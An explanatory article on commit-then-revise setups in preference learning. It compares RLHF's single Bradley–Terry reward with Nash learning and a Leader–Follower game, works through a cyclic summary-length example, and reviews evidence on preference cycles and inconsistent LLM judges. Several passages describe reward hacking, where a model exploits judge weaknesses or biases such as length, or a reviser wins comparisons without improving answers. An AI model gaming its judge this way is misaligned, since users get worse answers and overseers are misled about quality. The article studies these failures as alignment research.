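# Commit-then-revise setups as an alternative to a single reward score in preference learning

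## What is a commit-then-revise setup, and what would it replace?

A commit-then-revise setup gets an answer from a language model in two steps. The first step produces a draft that is then left unchanged. The second step uses that draft to try to produce an answer that people would prefer to it. Some researchers use this setup to improve answers when the model is in use, and others use it to train the model. In training, it is an alternative to the usual form of preference learning, where developers convert people's comparisons between answers into a single score for each answer and then train the model to maximize that score.

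*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft reply offers help and recommends an app. The researchers then tell the same model to point out anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it answers that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. They then tell it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

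In this example, the model criticises a single draft against a written instruction. Later in training, a separate model scores answers. Finally, crowdworkers compare the trained model's answers with those of other models. Only the crowdworkers are people, though people's preferences are the target throughout. A *judge* is whatever scores or compares answers in people's place, and much of the trouble with preference learning, whether it uses one move or two, arises because the judge's scores or comparisons don't match people's preferences.

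### The standard pipeline

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Next they gather comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. Then they let the language model answer more prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, and adjust it to raise the scores the reward model gives its answers.

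Preference learning uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book. The survey takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting data point consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The label does not record whether the annotator chose GPT-4's answer for its accuracy, its length or its polite caveat.

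A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have swapped for one that returns a single number. This number is the scalar reward r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model:

p(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this equation, the probability that people prefer y to y' depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so a reward of 5 has no meaning by itself. Developers fit the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as they can, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')) over all pairs, where y is the answer people chose. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the reward model puts the chosen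 answer ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it puts the rejected answer ahead by 2.

The assumption implies that leads add up. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. A then leads C by 2, so the formula predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, whatever people would in fact choose between the two. It also cannot represent a preference cycle, in which C also beats A.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model π to maximise

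J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward, over prompts x from the training set and answers y that π writes. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far π has moved from a reference model π₀, typically the model after the first fine-tuning. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over π's own answers. For an answer that π gives ten times as often as π₀ did, the log ratio is log 10, or about 2.3. The constant τ sets the weight of the penalty.

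The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a stand-in. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, raising its score without giving better answers. This is known as reward hacking, or gaming the judge.

In the exact solution of the objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under π₀ times e^(r(x, y)/τ). If two answers are equally likely under π₀ and their rewards differ by 1, the odds after training favor the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7 to 1 when τ is 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when τ is 0.1. With a weak penalty, training therefore pushes the model toward the highest-scoring answer, even when its lead is slight and a large minority of people would have chosen the other.

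RLHF is now only one part of a model's later training, which Lambert describes as also including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A commit-then-revise method could replace RLHF, the part that learns from preferences.

### Preference functions and judges

A reward model scores one answer at a time, whereas a preference function p(y ≻ y' | x) takes two answers and returns the probability that people prefer y to y'. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) interprets this as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y, and requires only that the probabilities for the two directions sum to one. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which a difference between two scores generates every probability. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves,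 but, as Munos and colleagues note, its loss function still comes from Bradley–Terry.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), which gives commit-then-revise its game-theoretic form, describes two common ways to obtain a preference function. Developers can train a model on human comparisons to predict which of two answers wins, or they can prompt an existing language model to choose, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt of this kind from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It tells the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie.

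Much of the appeal of labels from language models is that they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one from a language model less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and model labels are the reverse. That bias is a drawback for a reviser. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but training can exploit a steady bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

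*Constitutional AI* and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* use the term "preference model" differently. In the first paper, it assigns a score to any single answer, so it is a reward model in the sense above, while in the second it requires two answers as input.

### What counts as commit-then-revise

Three features define the setup. First, the draft exists before the revision and does not change afterward. Second, the reviser, which is the model or model role that writes the new answer, sees the actual draft. Third, the drafter's task is to answer a prompt, while the reviser's task is to improve on that particular draft.

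These conditions exclude some similar methods. In generate-and-rank methods, a model writes many answers and a judge picks one, but no answer is revised. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish these methods from correction for this reason in their critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* In Nash learning, two models answer the same prompt at the same time, and neither sees the other's text. Moving in sequence is not enough either. In STA-RLHF, a method described by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, the language model moves first and the reward model second, but the reward model adjusts scores and does not write an answer.

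One model can fill both roles. Pásztor and colleagues train a single network that receives the user's prompt when it drafts, and the prompt, the draft and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" when it revises.

### Revision in training and revision in use

Published work uses "self-correction" for both methods that change a model and methods that change only its output. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an early survey, distinguishes correction during training, while the model is writing an answer, and after the answer is complete. Kamoi and colleagues use the term only for refinement at inference, when the model is in use, and they include help from tools such as code interpreters and search engines. Self-revision is narrower because the same model writes both the draft and the new answer, with no outside feedback.

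Revision that happens only at inference doesn't change the model's parameters. Self-Refine (2023), for example, prompts a model to comment on its own output and then rewrite it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, groups Self-Refine with other methods applied after generation. It notes that these methods tend to use written critiques rather than scores alone, because a critique gives more detail about what to fix.

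Revision can also happen only in training. In the first stage of *Constitutional AI*, the researchers fine-tune a model on the final revisions, leaving out the drafts and critiques. The resulting model replies to users without a revision step.

Other methods train both the first answer and the revision, and keep both. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which is about writing code that reproduces a chart, begins reinforcement learning by sampling several revisions of one shared first answer, then trains both turns together. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) has an assistant draft a reply, predict how the user would respond, and use that prediction to decide whether to revise. The assistant follows the same process after training, when no reward is available, and the user sees only the final reply.

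### Four families

In the Leader–Follower game of Pásztor and colleagues, the Leader commits to a draft. The Follower reads the draft and writes an answer that the preference function should favour over it. The Leader learns to write drafts that are hard for the Follower to beat.

The best-known trained version of self-revision is SCoRe, introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024). One example in the paper gives a number n that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7 and asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7. The model's draft multiplies 4, 6 and 8 correctly but gives the remainder as 1. The model then receives a stock instruction that there *might* be an error, with no indication of whether the draft was wrong, and its revision gives the correct answer, 3.

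In critique followed by revision, a critic assesses the first answer in writing before the second is written, as in the wifi example. This family overlaps with self-revision when one model writes both answers and the critique, but the critic can also be a person, another model or a program that runs the code.

Debate is a borderline case of a commit-then-revise setup. Several models criticise one another's answers, and Cai and colleagues report that this can improve reasoning and factual accuracy without retraining. In some versions, the second speaker criticises the draft without offering a replacement, so any benefit goes to the judge.

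### Revising is not the same as doing without a score

It would be natural to suppose that a method with a reviser has left the scalar reward behind. Many have not. Kumar and colleagues reward both attempts for correctness, using a checker that knows the right answer, and add a bonus for progress from the draft to the revision as well as a KL penalty. The checker is absent when the model is in use, but a number per answer drove the training. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* uses one number per conversation. *Constitutional AI* revises in its first stage and in its second runs ordinary reinforcement learning against a scoring model. The two properties vary independently:

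| Method | Does the second move see a draft? | Does each answer get its own score in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | No second move | Yes |
| Nash learning (Munos and colleagues) | No | No |
| SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Leader–Follower game (Pásztor and colleagues) | Yes | No |

The Leader–Follower game still uses a number in training, p(y ≻ y' | x), but that number describes a pair of answers rather than a single answer. If Bradley–Terry holds and we ignore the KL penalty, the best revision is the same for every draft, because the answer with the highest reward has the best chance of being preferred over any of them. Reading the draft may still help the reviser find that answer, for instance by exposing a mistake. The best revision can change with the draft only when preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry form.

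The case for replacing the standard pipeline therefore depends on whether a draft, a reviser and a preference function together capture what people want better than one score per answer does. It also depends on what the reviser learns. Munos and colleagues suggest that training directly on preferences may avoid reward hacking, but Pásztor and colleagues list their method's reliance on a well-specified and representative preference function as a limitation. Their reviser trains against a judge and is given the text it has to beat, and it may learn to win the comparison without improving the answer.

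## When does a single reward score misrepresent people's preferences?

A reward model ranks answers from best to worst, so it misrepresents people when their majority choices do not fit any ranking. It can also misrepresent them when their choices do fit one, because the Bradley–Terry model determines how large each majority should be as well as which answer it should favor.

### A population with no best answer

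Suppose readers ask a model to summarise a long document. Answer A is one line, B is a paragraph and C is a page. 
Of the readers, 40% want as little text as possible and rank the answers A, B, C. Another 35% like the paragraph best and prefer too much text to too little, so they rank them B, C, A. The other 25% want the full page or, failing that, a line they can read at a glance, so they rank them C, A, B. Pásztor and colleagues compare preference learning methods using three groups with these rankings, without fixing the groups' sizes.

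Adding up the groups gives the preference function, here the share of readers who prefer the answer in the row to the answer in the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | – | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | – |

Each reader's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle: 65% prefer A to B (the 40% and the 25%), 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. No answer is a Condorcet winner, which is an answer that would win a majority against each of the others in a head-to-head comparison.

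No scores can reproduce these majorities, because they would need r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), which imply r(A) > r(C), while the 60% who prefer C to A require r(C) > r(A). This applies to any scoring rule under which the majority prefers the higher-scoring answer, including Bradley–Terry. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) also prove the converse, that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores ranks every pair as the majority does. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three answers is enough to detect any cycle.

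Bradley–Terry scores must match the choice probabilities as well as the order of the answers. The model sets the log odds of a choice, log(p / (1 − p)), equal to the difference between two rewards, and these differences sum to zero around any loop. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) turns this into an exact test. Bradley–Terry scores fit the choice probabilities if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared answers. For the three groups, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 0.619 + 1.099 + 0.405 = 2.123, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit.

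### The scores depend on which pairs people compared

Fitting a reward model to preferences that fail the test still produces the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If people compare all three pairs equally often, those scores rank the answers by their summed win rates, because the best fit matches each answer's predicted total of wins to its actual total. A's total is 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05, B's is 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10, and C's is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. B therefore gets the top score, and the fitted model predicts that 52% of readers prefer B to A, when only 35% do.

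Now suppose that nobody compared A with C. The scores can then match both remaining majorities exactly. A leads B by 0.62 and B leads C by 1.10, so A comes first and leads C by 1.72. The model predicts that 85% of readers prefer A to C. The true figure is 40%, but nothing in the data contradicts the prediction. Leaving out a different pair changes the result again:

| Pairs compared | Fitted rewards, lowest set to 0 | Top answer | What a majority prefers to it |
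|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | B 0.34, A 0.27, C 0 | B | A (65%) |
| A–B and B–C | A 1.72, B 1.10, C 0 | A | C (60%) |
| B–C and A–C | B 1.50, C 0.41, A 0 | B | A (65%) |
| A–C and A–B | C 1.02, A 0.62, B 0 | C | B (75%) |

With a weak enough KL penalty, even B's lead of 0.07 over A in the first row makes the trained model write B nearly every time.

According to Munos and colleagues, the reward depends on sampling because a reward model implicitly compares each answer with the answers in its training data. The language model writes different answers after each round of training, so developers have to learn the reward again. A preference function avoids this because the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B does not depend on how often answer C appears in the data. Developers can therefore keep the same preference model and train it on new comparisons.

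Munos and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage is complete only with unlimited data and a perfect fit. If nobody compared A with C, a preference model's estimate of how often people prefer A to C is also a guess. Unlike Bradley–Terry's estimate, it does not have to be derived from the other two pairs, and a few new comparisons of A with C can correct it without changing the estimates for those pairs.

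### Nash learning from human feedback

Once developers have a preference function, they still need to decide what the model should write when every answer loses to some other answer. Nash learning looks for a way of answering that no other way of answering beats. Munos and colleagues define the target as

π* = argmax over π of min over π' of p(π ≻ π')

where p(π ≻ π') is the average probability that people prefer an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π'. This is a game between two players who choose at the same time, each trying to write the preferred answer. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing alone. Since both players have the same options, each wins half the time.

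For the three groups, the solution is to write A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.3. To check it, take each answer's average win rate against that mixture, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as 0.5:

- A: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.50
- B: 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.50
- C: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

No single answer beats the mixture, so no other mixture of answers does either. A model that always gave the same answer would lose at least 60% of comparisons against an opponent chosen to beat it.

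Each answer's share of the mixture is twice the amount by which the majority between the *other two* exceeds 50%, so A gets 0.5 because 75% of readers prefer B to C. B gets the smallest share, even though it had the highest reward when people compared all pairs equally often. The shares also don't match the sizes of the groups. 35% of readers like B best but the model writes it 20% of the time, while 25% like C best and the model writes it 30% of the time.

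Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures suit a varied population better than a single answer, and that they respond more smoothly to changes in it. The three groups illustrate the smoother response. If 2% of readers move from the second group to the first, the groups become 42%, 33% and 25%, and the summed win rates become 1.09 for A and 1.08 for B. A now has the highest reward instead of B, so a model trained with a very weak penalty switches from nearly always writing B to nearly always writing A. The Nash mixture changes only from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.50, 0.16 and 0.34.

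A language model cannot list every answer and solve for the weights. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, instead approaches the solution by repeated play. The current model writes an answer, and an opponent, made by blending the current model with the reference model, writes another to the same prompt. The preference model gives the probability that people prefer the first answer. Training makes that answer more likely if the probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, with an adjustment for the KL penalty. The opponent is blended because two players who keep improving against each other's latest version can circle around the equilibrium without settling. In a simplified setting where the algorithm adjusts each answer's probability directly, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest version of the model converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so developers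 don't need to store earlier versions.

Pásztor and colleagues object that this randomness is unwelcome where consistency and reliability matter. With the mixture above, two people making the same request would get different kinds of summary 62% of the time. That may be harmless for a summary, but it would be hard to defend if A, B and C were conflicting pieces of medical advice. Language models vary their wording anyway, so the objection matters mainly where the answers differ in substance. In the sequential game, the solution can instead be a fixed draft and a fixed reply to it.

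Liu and colleagues see the same randomness as a benefit, because a model that always gives one answer ignores everyone who prefers another. They prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the Nash solution is random exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, the model always gives that answer.

### How often do preferences form cycles?

The three-group population shows that a single reward score can misrepresent people's preferences, but its group sizes were chosen to produce that result. How much this matters depends on how often people's preferences follow this pattern.

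Individuals seem to be a minor source of cycles. People sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but someone with a consistent ranking who chooses somewhat variably will occasionally do that by accident. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, note that researchers regularly document violations of transitivity, and that these pose little problem for economic models if they only reflect noisy decisions. Noise is hard to tell from a preference that really is cyclic. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticise that study for measuring intransitivity with an index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassify its participants using two formal models in which people have transitive preferences but choose variably. According to *Advancing preference testing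 in humans and animals*, analyses of several human and animal datasets found violations to be relatively scarce. Little of this evidence concerns long written answers, which people can compare on many more criteria.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's do. Liu and colleagues sampled the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the samples gave a cycle. They also prove that, with three or more labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of answers increases. This holds when every ranking is equally likely, and also under the Luce model, in which better answers tend to rank higher, as long as no answer's weight is more than a fixed multiple of another's.

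One cycle among a thousand answers is enough to satisfy the theorem, even if it involves answers that nobody would want. The result on Condorcet winners is more relevant to training, because training concentrates on the best answers. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n answers and three labelers. This result depends heavily on the limit on the weights, which prevents any answer from being far better than all its rivals. That limit is plausible for a request with many good answers, such as one for a poem, but much less so for a question with one correct answer.

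Pásztor and colleagues took 20 answers to each prompt, five from each of four language models, and found at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts. Most of these prompts had fewer than ten cycles, while about 2.5% of all prompts had a thousand or more. The votes came from five reward models rather than people. The models were trained on human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each had one vote, and the models for complexity and verbosity favored less complex and less verbose answers.

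Each voter was a reward model that ranked answers by a score, so none could produce a cycle alone. The cycles came from combining the votes, as in the three-group population. But the models often mispredicted the ratings. On validation data, the verbosity model picked the right answer 78% of the time and the others only 59% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the cycles may reflect these errors. Giving verbosity the same weight as correctness may also create conflicts that readers would not have.

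Other researchers create cycles on purpose. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a dataset that rates four answers to each prompt on four qualities, and selects three answers so that each one beats the next on a different quality. Such data can be used to test whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but not to estimate how common cycles are.

Human votes on language models suggest that a single score misrepresents people's preferences, but only slightly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* analyses Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, its dataset has 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cyclic patterns account for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where votes follow a single score and only sampling noise creates cycles. A gap that large would arise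 by chance less than 1% of the time. In the three-group population, cyclic patterns account for 86% of the variation.

Using scores loses correspondingly little information. Replacing the actual vote shares with the best Bradley–Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after correcting for noise, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a two-way vote. For the three groups, the loss is about 0.08 bits. The Arena result is also somewhat fragile, because if ties count as half a win for each side, the evidence for cycles falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These votes also rank models across many prompts, whereas preference learning ranks answers to a single prompt, so cycles on individual prompts could cancel out in the total.

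### Judges add cycles of their own

Language models that act as judges can be inconsistent in ways that people are not. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. The answers came from four sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8% when all three were similar in strength. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% in both cases.

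Much of this inconsistency came from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences for more than 96% of instructions. Averaging over both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17% to 44%. Some remained on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest the judge was applying different criteria to different pairs.

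Violation rates vary widely between judges and tasks. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) finds average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges of news summaries, with the violations mostly concentrated in a few documents. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These are all older models, and stronger ones may do better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that, across 20 models, more capable ones have fewer cycles in their own preferences (correlation −0.67), although the trend weakens after excluding models with strong position bias. But the later models in *LFQA-HP-1M* were less consistent than GPT-4o, so capability alone cannot explain the differences.

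A preference function designed to capture cycles in human preferences may instead learn cycles that people do not have if a language model serves as the judge. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), language models compared descriptions of moral violations, and their choices often did not fit any single ranking. Earlier research had found human moral judgments to be transitive once it allowed for variation in people's choices.

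### When a single score is good enough

A single reward score does little harm when preference cycles occur only among answers worse than the best one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, where three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. Nash learning always picks the fourth. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair also ranks it first, because its win rates against the other three sum to 1.56, compared with 1.52 for the next best answer.

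Ignoring a weak cycle also does little harm. In a cycle where every majority is 52%, whichever answer the model picks loses to its strongest rival by only 52 to 48. Judges' inconsistencies are mostly of this kind. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that close pairs account for most of them, and cites earlier research that attributes 85% to 90% of transitivity violations to ties. People also disagree with one another on close pairs.

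Scores can help correct an inconsistent judge. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models with one another across all the instructions, they found no cycles between models. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the results had a rank correlation of 96.4% with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval's usual method. Scoring also requires fewer judgments, since ranking 20 answers takes 20 scores but up to 190 pairwise comparisons.

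If one answer beats every other by majority vote (a Condorcet winner), Nash learning is guaranteed to find it, but a Bradley–Terry fit may not rank it first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* constructs a case in which A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, while B beats C with 88%. There is no cycle, and scores in the order A, B, C would match every majority. But the usual Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, because its large win over C raises its summed win rate to 1.28, compared with 1.20 for A. The paper attributes these preferences to uneven attention, since people may notice an obvious flaw in C when comparing it with B but look less carefully when A is involved.

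Munos and colleagues point out that maximising a score can conflict with winning comparisons even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose one model always writes an answer with a reward of 1, while another writes an answer with a reward of 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The second model has the higher average reward, 2.5 against 1, but people prefer its answer only 45% of the time. The conflict disappears if a model can always write the answer with a reward of 10, but the model's abilities or the KL penalty may prevent that.

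The argument that close pairs are harmless may also become weaker during training. As a model improves, it more often has to choose between good answers of similar quality, and GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent on those comparisons.

### Disagreement without a cycle

A more common problem arises even without cycles. If the full-page summary is removed and the same readers choose only between the line (A) and the paragraph (B), no cycle is possible. Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, with A ahead of B by 0.62. Training with a weak penalty then makes the model write A nearly every time, so the 35% of readers who prefer the paragraph almost never get it.

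Nash learning does no better here. A is now the Condorcet winner, so without a penalty the model always writes it. When C was available, the paragraph's supporters got their favourite 20% of the time because of the cycle, but now they never do. The protection for minorities that Liu and colleagues find in Nash learning therefore depends on there being no Condorcet winner. A preference function averages over people just as a reward does, because it gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one response to another.

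Cai and colleagues treat general preferences, which may include cycles, separately from heterogeneous preferences, where groups want different things and the developer has to balance them. Some methods for heterogeneous preferences combine each group's satisfaction into a measure of social welfare. Others train for several objectives and let the user or developer set the trade-off. The results depend heavily on how the developer weighs the groups, and people may misreport their preferences to shift the model toward what they want.

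The disagreement can be hard to see in the data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies choices made by language models and shows that a mixture of consistent rankings can look incoherent when pooled. The mixture can also look like one stable preference even though individual interactions differ. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that an even split may mean that people find two answers equally good or that they failed to notice an important difference, and collecting more votes of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. In the summary example, even from a perfect count of the votes, the developer would learn only that 65% prefer the line. To serve the other 35%, the model has to identify which kind of reader is asking.

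## How does the leader-and-follower game train a draft and a revision?

Nash learning deals with preference cycles by varying the model's answers at random. Pásztor and colleagues instead give the model a second turn, in a leader-and-follower game. Such games are also called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm commits to a decision before its rival responds.

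### The objective

Write π for the Leader's policy, which gives each possible draft a probability, and ω for the Follower's. For a prompt x, the Leader draws a draft y from π(y | x). The Follower then draws a revision y' from ω(y' | x, y), so its probabilities can differ from one draft to the next. Training aims for

max over π of min over ω of E[p(y ≻ y' | x)] + τF · KL(ω ‖ ω₀) − τL · KL(π ‖ π₀)

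The first term is the probability that people prefer the draft to its revision, averaged over prompts, drafts and revisions. The Leader is trained to raise it and the Follower is trained to lower it.

The other two terms are KL penalties, one for each player. The Follower's has weight τF and reference model ω₀, and the Leader's has weight τL and reference model π₀. A single chat model can serve as both references, because ω₀ is that model with the draft and a request to improve it added to the prompt. The Follower's penalty has a plus sign because the Follower minimises the objective.

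The two players compete over one objective, so the Leader gains when the Follower loses. The Leader therefore benefits from drafts that the Follower can beat only with replies the Follower's reference model would rarely produce.

The order of "max" and "min" reflects the order of play. The Leader chooses its policy first, on the assumption that the Follower will respond as well as it can. A pair of policies that solves the problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

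### Why the Leader gains nothing by randomising

In the usual Stackelberg game, the Follower knows the Leader's policy but not the move drawn from it. In this game, the Follower reads the draft itself. The summary example from the previous section shows how much this matters. Readers choose between summaries of a line (A), a paragraph (B) and a page (C), and 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

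Without the penalties, if the Follower knew only the policy, the Leader could win half the comparisons by playing the Nash mixture, which writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A Follower that reads the draft can answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader then wins 40% of comparisons with A, 35% with B and 25% with C. The Nash mixture would win 34.5% on average, so the Leader does better by always writing A.

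The same reasoning applies to any preference function. A Leader that randomises gets a weighted average of what each draft would score against its best reply, which cannot exceed the score of the best single draft. The Follower doesn't need to randomise either, because some reply is always at least as good as the rest. Pásztor and colleagues conclude that, without penalties, a solution always exists with a fixed draft and a fixed reply to each draft.

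That solution may not be unique. If the three groups of readers were equal in size, each draft would win a third of the time, and the Leader could choose any of them or any mixture. Pásztor and colleagues prove uniqueness only for the case where both penalties are positive. Both players then randomise, because the penalised solution gives some probability to every answer the reference model might write. With a weak enough penalty, the Leader can still choose the same draft almost every time. For example, if the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, and the Follower has no penalty, the Leader's odds of A over B are 1.6 to 1 when τL is 0.1 and 148 to 1 when it is 0.01.

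Another drawback of a fixed draft is that a small change in the mix of readers can change it entirely. If 3% of readers move from the group that likes the line best to the group that likes the paragraph best, the Leader switches from A to B, while the Nash mixture only shifts from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. In this respect, the Leader behaves like a model trained on a single reward.

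### Solving the game backwards

The Follower moves last, so its problem has to be solved first. For a given prompt and draft, it maximises

E[p(y' ≻ y | x)] − τF · KL(ω ‖ ω₀)

This is the RLHF objective again, except that the draft joins the prompt and the reward is the probability that people prefer the revision to the draft. The solution therefore has the same form:

ω*(y' | x, y) = ω₀(y' | x, y) · e^(p(y' ≻ y | x)/τF) / Z(x, y)

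Z(x, y) is the sum of ω₀(y' | x, y) · e^(p(y' ≻ y | x)/τF) over all possible revisions y'. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the draft is A and the reference model is equally likely to reply with any of the three summaries. With τF at 0.1, the Follower writes C 69% of the time, repeats A 25% of the time and writes B 6% of the time. With τF at 1, it stays close to its reference, writing C 37% of the time, A 34% and B 29%. The preference function only ranges from 0 to 1, so the penalty has to be small for the Follower to respond to preferences.

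The Leader's policy π does not appear in this solution, so the best reply to a given draft stays the same however often the Leader writes that draft. According to Pásztor and colleagues, this makes the Follower's task easier to learn than a player's task in Nash learning, where the opponent keeps changing during training and the player can't see its answer.

To find the Leader's policy, insert the Follower's solution into the objective. Taking logs of the formula above gives log(ω*/ω₀) = p(y' ≻ y | x)/τF − log Z(x, y). Averaging this over the Follower's revisions and multiplying by τF gives the Follower's penalty:

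τF · KL(ω* ‖ ω₀) = E[p(y' ≻ y | x)] − τF · log Z(x, y)

The Leader's expected win rate is 1 − E[p(y' ≻ y | x)]. When the two are added, the expectations cancel and leave a score for each draft:

s(x, y) = 1 − τF · log Z(x, y)

The Leader maximises the average of this score minus its own penalty, so π*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(s(x, y)/τL).

In their proof, Pásztor and colleagues score the Leader only by its expected win rate against ω*, omitting the Follower's penalty that their objective includes. Their uniqueness result still holds, since any fixed score leads to a unique policy, but the omission may change how the Leader ranks drafts.

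For example, suppose τF is 0.1 and there are two drafts. The first ties with every possible reply except one, which people prefer to it 90% of the time and which the reference model writes 1% of the time. The second loses to every reply 60% of the time. The second draft has the higher win rate against the Follower, 0.40 to 0.36, but the first has the higher full score, 0.46 to 0.40, because the Follower has to move far from its reference to exploit the first draft's weakness.

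In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) solve the game for any Follower payoff and obtain the full score. They apply this solution mainly to a game in which the Follower looks for answers on which several preference models disagree. If the payoff is instead p(y' ≻ y | x), their Leader's policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(−(τF/τL) · log Z(x, y)). This matches the policy above, since the constant 1 in s(x, y) affects every draft equally.

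### Each player still maximises a number

In the derivation, each player maximises an average score minus a KL penalty, as a model does in RLHF, so the game differs less from training on a single reward score than it may seem. However, the Follower's score depends on the draft, so the same revision can score high after one draft and low after another. The Leader's score depends on the best reply to its draft.

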